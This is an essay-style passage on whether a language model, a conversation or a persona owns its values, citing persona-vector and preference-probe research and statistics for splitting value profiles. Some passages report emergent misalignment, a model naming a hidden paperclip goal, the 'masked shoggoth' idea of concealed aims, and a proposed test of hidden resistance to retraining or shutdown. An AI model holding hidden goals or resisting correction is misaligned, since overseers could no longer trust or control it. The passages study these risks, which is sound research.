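Goldstein and Lederman link values to prediction by defending interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines the view by patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole, so it doesn't require any particular internal mechanism. Chalmers is more cautious about whether the mental states are real. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to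 Language Models*, he attributes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

Both works reject the model as the owner of values because its behaviour varies too much. Chalmers adds that a model is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere, and that it doesn't change during a conversation. These two points would count against treating the model as a conversation partner even if it behaved the same everywhere, so only the variation in its behaviour bears on whether one profile can describe its values.

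Goldstein and Lederman also require that the smaller unit not be too small. Without that condition, one could keep dividing until each sentence had its own values, since a desire to write exactly that sentence predicts it perfectly. In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein attributes the beliefs and desires to agents that correspond roughly to conversations.

The strength of the second premise depends on how accurate predictions must be and how people use the model. Suppose Alder puts honesty above winning in 90% of its choices as the Assistant but in only 10% as a ruthless strategist. A single ranking with honesty first predicts half its choices if the two personas are equally common, but 86% if the Assistant accounts for 95% of use. A separate ranking for each persona predicts 90% in either case. So the premise is fairly weak for a model that nearly always answers as the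 Assistant, especially given the evidence that broad priorities stay stable across tasks. It is much stronger across personas, since Llama's utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump were largely unrelated.

### Candidates smaller than the model

Hardware is a poor candidate for what holds the values, because providers can send successive messages of one conversation to servers in different states, and a single processor handles many conversations at once. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers the search for a physical location futile. The choice of server also makes no difference to a value profile, because the same model computes practically the same probabilities on any server.

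Philosophers therefore look for units in the computation itself. One is the virtual instance, which is the model running in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart, which a customer can use as one object although computers around the world store and update it. Chalmers favours another unit, the thread, which is the conversation as a whole, even if the service switches to a different model partway through.

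Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas. On the instance-persona view, values belong to the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, they belong to the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona's behaviour in any conversation where that persona appears.

The views differ in how many owners of values they count. Suppose one user talks to the Assistant persona of a model called Alder, which changes to a mystic persona halfway through. A second user also starts with Alder's Assistant, but the service then switches the conversation to another model, Birch, which continues as its own Assistant.

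| Candidate | Owners of values in the two conversations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Alder; Birch | 2 |
| Virtual instance | Alder in the first conversation; Alder in the second; Birch in the second | 3 |
| Thread | The first conversation; the second conversation | 2 |
| Instance-persona | Alder's Assistant in the first; the mystic; Alder's Assistant in the second; Birch's Assistant | 4 |
| Model-persona | Alder's Assistant, in both conversations; the mystic; Birch's Assistant | 3 |

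Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because a network stores intermediate results for each token it reads, and its later predictions draw on them. In one experiment, Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line, which ended with the words "starving rabbit". If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the stored results. It would have to compute its own, which might lead it to end the line with "habit".

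A change of model partway through a conversation is also a good reason not to attribute one set of values to the whole of it. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, for instance, differ in average caution, so a profile of a conversation that switched from one to the other would mix their levels.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single conversation has a persisting mind behind it, because only the transcript and the unchanged network connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the results the model stores from earlier tokens provide far richer connections. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). Birch could answer that the same model can rebuild nearly all of these results from the transcript, as providers usually do when they move a conversation between servers.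 But the rebuilt results still affect the rest of the reply. That continuity may be enough for predicting which values a conversation will express, whether or not it amounts to a persisting mind.

### An actor who plays a villain

An actor playing Iago in *Othello* lies and schemes on stage for three hours every night, and a desire for revenge predicts nearly everything the actor does there. If we inferred the actor's values from the performance alone, we would conclude that the actor has a villain's values for the length of the play. Most people would reject that conclusion because they also consider how the actor behaves outside the role. If a lamp fell on a colleague during the play, the actor would stop performing and help.

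For the actor, then, the larger unit gives the better answer, whereas the argument recommends a smaller unit for models. This is because an actor has a life offstage, and one fairly coherent set of preferences both predicts that life and explains why the actor took the part. A language model always writes as some character or from some point of view, so it is less clear what would count as its life offstage.

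Beckmann and Butlin suggest an answer by distinguishing personas from roles. They use "persona" to mean a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that recurs across conversations, such as the Assistant. A role is a shallower performance that a persona can give. They cite experiments in which a model refused harmful requests when it played Voldemort while remaining the Assistant, while a model that researchers had pushed more deeply into the character did not. In other work they cite, models that convincingly played historical figures kept largely the same internal representations of what is true.

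On this account, the refusal, like the falling lamp, shows that the Assistant's values still govern the conversation, although most of the text sounds like Voldemort. The virtual instance view and both persona views can accept this, because the Assistant's preferences predict the whole conversation, including the refusal, better than Voldemort's do. A questionnaire alone would not reveal this, since either a role or a deeper persona could answer that it wants power. The objection that persona tests measure acting therefore applies most clearly to roles.

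### A persona that changes midway

Chalmers regularly receives emails from people who believe their long chats with a model have brought out a new, conscious entity. He calls this kind of character Aura. Beckmann and Butlin describe work in which Lu and colleagues produced a similar character in Qwen 3 32B by gradually asking the model to focus on its own experience. A value score averaged over the whole of such a conversation would describe neither the Assistant nor Aura.

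On the virtual instance view, this conversation has one owner whose values changed. People can change as drastically. After an iron rod passed through the brain of the railway worker Phineas Gage, acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally think he was the same man before and after the accident. Gage kept his memories, and Aura also has access to everything the Assistant wrote and to the results the network stored along the way. On the instance-persona view, Aura is a new individual that begins with another's memories, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that this is a real drawback of the view.

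But if incoherence disqualifies the model as the owner of values, it should also count against a conversation in which the persona changes. A defender of the conversation can reply that values may change over time, as they do in people. A defender of the model could then ask why values may vary over time but not across conversations. The best answer is probably that earlier parts of a conversation influence later ones, whereas two separate conversations with one model can show opposite values at the same moment without influencing each other. Chalmers accepts a trade-off here, since units bounded by a persona would be less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified.

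On the model-persona view, conversations that share no memory are also connected. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who grows attached to Aura, loses the account and then gets the same model to take on the character again. It seems natural to say that the user has, to some extent, recovered Aura, even though the new Aura remembers nothing. Two Auras running at the same time could also hold contradictory beliefs because their users told them different things.

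These problems are more serious for identifying a mind than for measuring values. A profile requires dispositions that recur, and they can recur in conversations that share no memories or news. But the meaning of a published average does depend on what the values belong to. Anthropic's average for Sonnet 4.6 covers about 103,000 conversations. It describes one thing that researchers observed many times if the values belong to a persona that extends across conversations. If they belong to each conversation separately, the average is a population statistic, like a national average over citizens.

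If training made every persona except the Assistant unreachable, each model would have only one persona. Beckmann and Butlin note that the model-persona view would then amount to the model view. The argument against model-level values therefore depends partly on how thorough the training is.

### Whether the rule belongs to the model

The main objection to all the smaller units is that something has to determine which values appear where. When Alder scores 8 for caution in coding and 1 in fiction, the trained network and the context together produce those scores. We can write this as a rule:

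values expressed = f(context)

The network determines f, which stays the same in every conversation but differs between networks. On this view, the model has values in the form of a rule rather than a list. The rule resembles the if–then patterns that Mischel and Shoda found in children, and a child with such a pattern is still considered one person. Beckmann and Butlin support part of the objection. They argue that character resides in the model as well as in the instance, because the model sustains the traits that reappear across conversations.

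A critic can accept that the rule f belongs to the model but deny that it is a single profile. The rule gives each value a separate number in every context, so averaging them into one number per value discards most of the rule.

It is also doubtful that every such rule amounts to having values. An actor's knowledge of how Iago would behave is lasting and predicts the performance, but it isn't a desire for revenge. A network that can continue anyone's writing has such a rule for every character it can portray. Any system with regular behaviour has a rule like f, so the existence of f can't settle the dispute.

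It matters more whether the rule has a simple explanation. A model might defer to a manager about a deadline but refuse to falsify accounts because it weighs both cooperation and honesty in every case. One set of preferences would then predict both answers, so the second premise would fail for those contexts. The premise holds if the only way to predict the model's answers is to know which character it is playing.

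Goldstein and Lederman's description of desires falls between these cases. They say an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals the prompt adds. The desires to be helpful, honest and harmless are the same in every conversation, so they could also describe the model, or at least its Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin object that this description doesn't predict what Aura wants, since Aura wants other things although no user has instructed it to. They would first identify the persona and then predict from its values. This is still a rule, but it is a short one if a model has only a few stable personas.

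### How training selects a persona

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines a character the network could already simulate, a view they call the "persona selection model." On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. To predict what the network will learn from a reply, they ask what sort of character would write it.

This accounts for a surprising result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly adds security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more plausible. The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule:

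new odds of malicious = old odds × P(reply if malicious) / P(reply if helpful)

Suppose the odds of a malicious character rather than a helpful one start at 1 to 99, and the malicious character is 50 times as likely to write insecure code unasked. After one example, the probability of a malicious character is 34%, and after two independent examples it is 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might write it equally often, so the odds would stay the same. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the predicted direction is right. When researchers added such requests to the training prompts, the models no longer became broadly misaligned.

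Other evidence comes from what models write about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining sugar cravings. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, which is familiar from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal. The network more likely drew on characters in its training data.

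Some behaviour fits the persona theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first said no, then said yes and apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network tried to portray a consistent character but failed, as an actor given contradictory directions might. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any behaviour that doesn't fit a character could be called a poor portrayal of one.

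They also leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. The network may be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, in which case a complete profile of the Assistant would cover all the values at work in an ordinary chat. Alternatively, the network may have hidden aims and play the Assistant only because this serves them. People in AI safety call this view the masked shoggoth, after a monster from horror fiction. On this view, even perfectly consistent answers from the Assistant could fail to reveal the values that matter most.

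### Persona directions inside the network

A model's answers alone may not show which of these views is right, so researchers also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A direction assigns a weight to each number in a list, and the weighted sum measures how far the activation lies along that direction. To find a direction for a trait such as malice, researchers prompt a model to show the trait, then to suppress it, and compare the activations. Adding the resulting direction to the activations makes the model's replies more malicious, and subtracting it makes them less so. Researchers call these directions persona vectors because they change the model's apparent personality.

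Lu and colleagues had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, including an analyst, a librarian and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Four directions captured 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main direction, which the researchers call the Assistant Axis, runs from roles close to the Assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. Steering along this axis also made models more helpful and agreeable before any post-training, which supports the claim that post-training selects from characters the network already has.

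In the Aura conversation, Qwen's activations moved steadily away from the Assistant's end of the axis. When the researchers kept them from moving too far, the Aura-like replies disappeared. The position on the axis therefore helps cause the change of persona.

Beckmann and Butlin tested how the persona lasts from one reply to the next. In a finished Aura conversation, they shifted only the stored results for the model's earlier replies, by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, and left the text unchanged. All ten answers to "who are you?" described the model as a "ghost in the machine" with the original results, and all ten described it as a language model with the altered ones. On 12 other questions, the average score for Aura-like answers fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. This is a small test on one model, but it suggests that a persona depends partly on what the network has stored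 during the conversation. That favours the instance-persona view over any account based only on the trained network.

Persona views also need a way to tell where one persona ends and another begins. Beckmann and Butlin propose that activations tend to settle into a few separate regions, one for each persona. They find some support in experiments where training on bad medical advice and training on reckless advice about extreme sports moved models in nearly the same direction. Other researchers found it difficult to steer a model back after a conversation had made it malicious. So far, however, such evidence exists only for the Assistant, the malicious persona and perhaps Aura. If characters instead shade into each other gradually, the number of personas in a model depends partly on where someone draws the lines, and a separate profile for each would be equally arbitrary.

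### One probe and seven personas

Persona directions show which character is active, but not how the network ranks options for that character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied this ranking, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They first had the model, with no persona assigned, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real chat requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit a utility to each task from these choices.

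They then recorded the activations at the token that closes the user's message, just before the model would start to answer. A linear probe learned to predict the utilities from these activations:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the activation for a task, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The term w · x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight. The researchers fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to adjust it and tested it on the rest. Its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87, and at 0.83 for topics left out of the fitting. A similar probe on a separate program that encodes text content did worse, so the first probe probably uses more than the topic.

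The weights also define a direction, which the researchers used to change Gemma's choices. They added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% to 99% between the strongest push against it and the strongest push in its favour.

Next, they tested whether the direction works for personas other than the Assistant: Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and an evil persona who enjoys making people suffer. They measured each persona's utilities separately, then applied the Assistant's probe to the activations recorded while the model played that persona.

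The evil persona gives the clearest result. Its utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so it tended slightly to prefer what the Assistant disliked. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should also have correlated negatively with the evil persona's utilities. Instead, they correlated at +0.243. This accounts for only about 6% of the variance, but the positive sign suggests that the probe had learned more than the Assistant's preferences. In all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the test persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did.

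Gilg and colleagues also compared 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics. They gave the model a finished reply to each and subtracted the average score for the harmless version from the score for the harmful one.

| Source of the score | As the Assistant | As the evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the separate text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

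Gemma's score reversed with the persona, while the score based on the text alone only moved closer to zero. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the gap shrank without reversing.

### Shared machinery and different rankings

Two personas can share a way of valuing things and still rank them differently, because the activation depends on both the task and the persona:

predicted utility = w · x(task, persona) + b

The persona changes x but leaves the weights w the same, as two judges can use the same scoreboard and award different marks. The marks below are invented.

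| Task | Mark as the Assistant | Mark as the evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday poem | +2 | −1 |
| Write a phishing email | −3 | +2 |

One part of the network combines the task with the active persona to produce a score, and later parts favour the task with the higher score. A researcher who learned to read the score while the Assistant persona was active could also read it for the evil persona. Adding to a task's score would change either persona's choice. Gilg and colleagues found this effect for all six assigned personas, with the chance of choosing the favoured task rising on average from about 5% to 95%.

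When the researchers pushed the evil persona towards a harmless task, it chose that task against its instructions, which suggests that the direction doesn't simply represent obedience to them. The probe method also worked on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned a character through training and received no persona prompt. A malicious version's utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary Assistant's utilities and 0.25 with the predictions of the Assistant's probe.

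According to these results, personas share at least some of the network's machinery for valuing, but the ranking of values depends on the persona. A value profile describes that ranking, so the results favour a separate profile for each persona.

It is uncertain how general the sharing is. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 122B to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe barely correlated with the sadist's utilities (−0.10), and the sadist's probe barely correlated with the Assistant's (+0.05). Perhaps thorough training creates a separate set of preferences, or perhaps personas share machinery in smaller models because those models have less capacity. Steering this larger model also had only about a fifteenth of the effect it had on Gemma. Even in Gemma, removing the direction left 98% to 99% of choices the same, so other parts of the network must carry enough information to choose without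 it.

### The search for a preference beneath the personas

If one hidden agent played all the personas, its preferences might show through in each of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for this shared influence, which they call an attractor. They applied probes trained on one persona to another and examined the part of the predictions that the second persona's own utilities didn't explain. This remainder correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at 0.29 with the Assistant's. After they also removed the training persona's influence, what was left most resembled the mathematician, followed by the Assistant, which was about level with Aura and the strategist. They found no clear sign of one set of preferences beneath all the personas.

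This is evidence against the idea that every character is the Assistant in disguise, at least in Gemma. It is weaker evidence against a masked shoggoth, because on that view the Assistant is also a mask. The shoggoth's hidden preferences need not resemble those of the Assistant or the other measured personas, and the researchers compared the remainder only with those seven. They also trained every probe to predict a persona's choices between tasks. An agent that played its characters faithfully would have the evil persona pick the phishing email and the mathematician pick the proof, so its own preferences might not affect these choices.

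A stronger test would use choices that would matter to a hidden agent, such as whether developers retrain the network or shut it down. Researchers would measure those choices under many personas, including some with good reasons to welcome retraining, and check whether the same preference appeared under all of them even when the personas didn't explain it. Such a preference would be evidence that the value belongs to the model, but not finding one would be only weak evidence against this if the model could detect that the choices had no real consequences.

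## Splitting the profile into separate variables

The probe experiments on Gemma suggest that each persona has its own ranking of tasks. If so, researchers can publish a separate profile for each persona instead of one average, and can do the same for tasks and languages. This is called disaggregation, a term from fairness research, where "disaggregated evaluation" means measuring how well an AI system works for each group of people (*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, 2024). Each extra score requires its own set of answers, so the added detail has to justify collecting them.

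### One data set reported five ways

The table gives invented caution scores, from 0 to 10, for two models that each answer as the Assistant persona and as a pirate. Each score is an average over so many answers that chance has little effect on it.

| Model | Persona | Coding | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Assistant | 9 | 5 |
| Alder | Pirate | 7 | 3 |
| Birch | Assistant | 5 | 5 |
| Birch | Pirate | 3 | 3 |

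Here are four ways to summarise these scores. A fifth, the multilevel model, needs a formula.

| Form of report | Alder | Birch | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with its spread | 6 (standard deviation 2.2) | 4 (standard deviation 1.0) | What the scores vary with |
| Profile per context | Coding 8, fiction 4 | Coding 4, fiction 4 | The effect of the persona |
| Profile per persona | Assistant 7, pirate 5 | Assistant 5, pirate 3 | The effect of the task |
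| Two clusters | 8 (coding), 4 (fiction) | 5 (Assistant), 3 (pirate) | A grouping that fits both models |

Reporting the spread alongside the mean takes almost no extra work. The spread shows that Alder's caution varies more than Birch's, but not when Alder is more or less cautious. Researchers can also separate the spread by source. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of work on evaluation statistics at the US standards agency, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent across repeats of the same question but did much better on some questions than on others. On problems about logical validity, they were less consistent across repeats and varied less between questions.

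A separate profile for each context shows that Alder's average lead of 2 points comes from a lead of 4 in coding and none in fiction. Trhlik and colleagues favour this form. They describe a model's preferences as a family of stances, one for each context, and propose that researchers publish every claim about a model with the framings that produced it. But researchers have to choose the contexts and collect enough answers in each.

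With a profile per persona, Alder leads by 2 points both as the Assistant and as the pirate, which hides the fact that it leads only in coding. Personas also don't combine simply. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that some persona attributes that work well alone in simulating people work much worse in larger combinations. A researcher therefore can't work out the profile of a devout retired farmer by adding up separate results for religion, age and occupation.

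Clustering lets an algorithm find the groups, which helps when nobody knows in advance what matters. In the invented data, it divides Alder's scores by task and Birch's by persona, so the two models' groups can't be compared. In real data, Xiao and colleagues found that when Qwen3-32B answered as many different personas, its answers formed separate clusters instead of spreading out. But groups can be unstable. When Trhlik and colleagues clustered countries by how a model had judged them, the groups changed from one setting to the next.

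A multilevel model, which is a statistical model and not a language model, keeps all the scores and describes them as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + persona + context + interactions + remainder

The invented scores have an overall mean of 5. Alder adds 1 and Birch subtracts 1, the Assistant adds 1 and the pirate subtracts 1, and coding adds 1 and fiction subtracts 1. The interaction between model and context adds 1 for Alder in coding and for Birch in fiction, and subtracts 1 for the other two pairings. For Alder as a pirate in fiction, this gives 5 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 3. The remaining interactions are zero, so five numbers (the mean, the three main effects and this interaction) reproduce all eight scores.

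Leaving out interactions between persona and scenario can make a persona look unimportant. *Measure what Matters* (2025) used situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and ask what the respondent would do. The scenario explained about 39% of the variance in answers and the persona about 3.7%. The analysis had no interaction term, so any interaction effects were included in the remaining 57%, and the 3.7% is a lower bound on how much personas matter.

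Multilevel models also take more work. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends them for AI evaluations but notes that researchers must choose starting assumptions about each term and run a series of checks on the result.

### When a part deserves its own score

A separate score for a context is justified only if the difference between contexts is larger than chance and wording could explain. The difference should also recur on new questions. If Alder scores 4 points higher in coding than in fiction on one set of prompts, a second set should show a similar gap. This check matters most when researchers have looked at many contexts and picked out the most extreme, since part of an extreme result is usually luck. Finally, the separate score should predict some behaviour better than the average does. For example, a caution score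 for coding might be justified if it predicts how often a model asks before deleting a file better than the overall caution score does.

People who design exams have a similar problem, because candidates want to know their strengths and weaknesses as well as their total. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed judging a subscore, the score for one part of an exam, by the size of its errors compared with an estimate based on the total. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, put the criterion in terms of prediction. A subscore is worth reporting if it predicts the result of a parallel test of the same skill better than the total does. They give an approximate rule:

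value ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the exam

The correlation is corrected for measurement error, and a ratio above 1 means the subscore adds information beyond the total. On an exam for doctors in training, one subscore had a reliability of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.41 with the rest, for a ratio of 1.3. Another was reasonably reliable at 0.73, but its correlation was 0.97 and its ratio only 0.9, because the total already covered what it measured. Only two of the exam's six subscores had ratios clearly above 1.

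The rule's numbers come from simulated exams, so researchers shouldn't apply them directly to value scores. The criterion still applies, but the future measure should include behaviour as well as another questionnaire, because Song and colleagues found that questionnaire profiles were a weak guide to how models behave in conversation.

### Too many parts and partial pooling

Ten values, five tasks, ten personas and 20 languages make 10,000 separate scores for each model, which would require 300,000 answers at 30 per score. Evaluators who can't collect enough answers often drop the smallest groups or merge them into an "other" category, according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Splitting the profile into more parts also increases the risk of false alarms. If a team tests 20 contexts that don't really differ from the average,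 each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference.

Partial pooling is a compromise between one average and thousands of separate scores. It pulls each context's mean towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the context has few answers:

estimate = w × context mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = T / (T + S/n)

T is the variance between contexts, S is the variance of answers within a context, and n is the number of answers in that context. The weight has the same form as the reliability formula, with contexts in place of models. Suppose T is 1, S is 9, the overall mean for caution is 6 and the mean for legal questions is 8.

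| Answers to legal questions | w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 7.8 |

With three answers, a mean of 8 could easily be luck, so the estimate moves only a quarter of the way from 6 to 8. With 27 answers it moves three quarters of the way.

A standard example concerns radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Gelman (2005), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, analysed measurements from 919 houses in the 85 counties of Minnesota. The purpose was to find the dangerous counties, which is impossible if every county gets the same estimate. But a separate estimate for each county gave an implausibly high figure for Lac Qui Parle County, which had only two measured houses. When Gelman predicted radon levels in houses left out of the analysis, the typical error was 0.84 with one estimate for all counties,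 0.86 with separate estimates and 0.79 with partial pooling.

Pooling also works for language models. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato and Akpinar (2024) estimated a model's accuracy on separate topics by combining each topic's own average with a prediction from the other topics. The combined estimate was consistently more precise than either one alone. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to moral choices. They had models judge car-crash dilemmas for 20 countries, using four personas per country (three age groups and a national average). They also pulled each decision towards the average of earlier decisions for the same country. The method brought the choices of six of the seven models 10% to 24% closer to those of people in these countries,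 and most of the gain came from the personas and the pull towards the country's average.

Gelman warns against treating the terms of a multilevel model as causes. Within a county, houses with basements had about twice as much radon as houses without, yet counties with more basements tended to have lower levels overall. Digging basements wouldn't lower a county's radon, because the share of basements probably reflects something else, such as the soil. Likewise, if a multilevel model of logged conversations shows that a language model is more cautious in coding, the reason may be what programmers ask.

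Pooling can also reduce the average error over all groups while increasing the error for a group far from the overall mean, as *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows. With T = 1, S = 9 and three answers, a context's own mean has an expected squared error of 3. Pooling cuts this to 0.75 if the context's true score is 1 point from the overall mean, but raises it to 5.25 if the true score is 3 points away. Pooling would therefore make a context with unusually low caution look safer than it is.

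Cheaper ratings are another way to afford more parts. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine a few trusted labels with cheap scores for every item, such as ratings from a second language model. They developed the method for accuracy, but it would also work for value ratings:

estimate = human mean − β × (judge's mean on the human-rated replies − judge's mean on all replies)

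Suppose people rate 50 of 500 coding replies for caution and give them an average of 5.8. The judge model averages 6.4 on those 50 and 6.0 on all 500, which suggests that the 50 happened to be more cautious than usual. The human average is therefore lowered by the 0.4 difference times β, a weight that depends on how closely the judge's scores track the human ones. If β is 0.5, the estimate drops to 5.6. A judge that always scores 1 point too high doesn't change the estimate, because the extra point is in both of its averages and cancels. If the judge's scores explain half the variation in human ratings, the estimate is about as precise as one from 90 human ratings alone.

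### Whether persona effects carry over to another model

Partial pooling shares information between the contexts of one model. Sharing it between models would reduce the measurement needed even further, since a team could measure how personas change one model's answers and apply the pattern to the next. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a partly or fully post-trained version of it.

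The researchers wrote 287 persona statements covering 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality and risk tolerance. The models then chose between two options, such as joining a neighbourhood clean-up or visiting an exhibition. A persona effect is the change in the log odds of option A when one attribute changes:

effect = log(P(A)/P(B)) with one statement − log(P(A)/P(B)) with the other

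If a model picks A with 80% probability as a risk-taker and 50% as a cautious person, the effect is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39.

Zhou and colleagues predicted each persona effect after post-training by multiplying the effect in the base model by a number they call a gain. The simplest prediction, shared scaling, uses one gain for all effects. The detailed one uses a separate gain for each of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type (opinions, decisions and social judgements). They fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. On their scale, 100 points is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting no persona effects.

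Separate gains beat shared scaling by 3.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 points in Qwen2.5. In the other five pairs, the difference could have been due to chance. In OLMo-3, post-training strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender for all three question types, and a single gain can't describe both changes. Even in OLMo-3, separate gains removed only about 8% of the squared error that shared scaling left.

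The researchers then used the gains from one pair to predict another, in all 42 directions, adjusting the overall strength of the borrowed gains for the new pair. The predictions were still worse than shared scaling in 40 directions, significantly so in 29. A more flexible version added a second adjustable number that could weaken or remove the borrowed pattern's influence. This eliminated the significant losses but brought no significant benefit, with a median improvement of 0.03 points. For OLMo-3, its own gains improved predictions by 3.1 points, while borrowed gains worsened them by an average of 1.8 points in the simpler version and improved them by 0.19 in the flexible one.

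Rewording the prompt also made the old gains work less well within each model. The new wording described the persona in the third person and asked for "the respondent's selection". Newly fitted gains beat the old ones by 0.8 to 3.9 points in all six pairs tested, even after an adjustment for overall strength. The old gains often remained useful when only the worked examples in the prompt or the persona's country changed.

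For six post-trained models, the researchers also predicted the persona effects under the new wording directly from the effects under the old wording. The table shows two contrasting results, in points.

| Prediction after rewording | Qwen3 | OLMo-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Old effects, unchanged | 28 | 70 |
| Old effects, all multiplied by one number | 81 | 70 |
| Old effects, with a new gain for each combination | 83 | 75 |

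In Qwen3, rewording mostly changed the strength of all the effects together, so one multiplier corrected most of the error. In OLMo-3, a single multiplier didn't help, because the effects had changed relative to each other.

A simple comparison of the gains would not have shown this. When both the wording and the examples changed, the correlations between the old and new gains were 0.97 to 0.99 without subtracting the means, but only 0.15 to 0.63 after subtracting them. Suppose two attributes have gains of 1.1 and 0.9 under one wording and 0.9 and 1.1 under another. Without subtracting the means, the correlation is 0.98, although the order of the two attributes has reversed. Two models' value profiles can look alike for the same reason, if the values that all models favour dominate the comparison.

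These results support measuring the parts of a profile separately in each model. If religion strongly affects one model's answers, its effect relative to other attributes may not be the same in another model. The evidence is strongest for OLMo-3. In most of the other pairs, one multiplier did nearly as well as 171, so a borrowed pattern could add little. This is also a reason not to split a profile finely by default. The study covered small models and forced choices, and it measured answers to individual questions, not value scores.

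Measuring new gains takes many prompts, about 36,700 for each pair of models at 64 questions per attribute. With only eight questions per attribute, new gains fitted separately did worse than the old ones in all 12 settings tested. Pooling helped here too. Pulling the new gains towards the old pattern made them better than simple reuse, but pulling them towards one shared gain worked about as well. The flexible form of reuse still did better than new measurement in 11 of the 12 settings with eight questions, but did worse in all 12 with 64.

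Zhou and colleagues also inserted single traits into full persona descriptions. In the base models, the traits kept only 2% to 10% of the effect they had alone. In a separate comparison with US surveys, models got the direction of differences between human groups right 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. A persona can therefore have a consistent effect on a model's answers without making them match those of the people it describes.

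### Objections to separate scores

Critics can object that the parts, like most of the exam subscores, are too strongly correlated to count as separate variables. This is a good objection when the aim is to rank models, because their order doesn't change if they all become less cautious in fiction by the same amount. Predicting a model's caution in fiction also requires the size of that drop, but one number is enough for all the models. A multilevel model includes that number as a context term, without a separate fiction score for each model.

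The objection that contexts have no natural list is harder to answer. Coding could be one context or could be split into debugging and code review, and every further split leaves fewer answers in each context. Trhlik and colleagues expected other writing tasks to fall near or between the five settings they chose. But they also name legal, medical and research texts as gaps, and think that wider coverage would probably reveal more instability. A multilevel model can treat the tested contexts as a sample and estimate how far a new one might differ. If T is 1 and the context means follow a bell curve, about 95% of new contexts should have a mean within 2 points of the overall mean. This holds only if the new contexts resemble the tested ones, and medical advice may not resemble the writing tasks tested.

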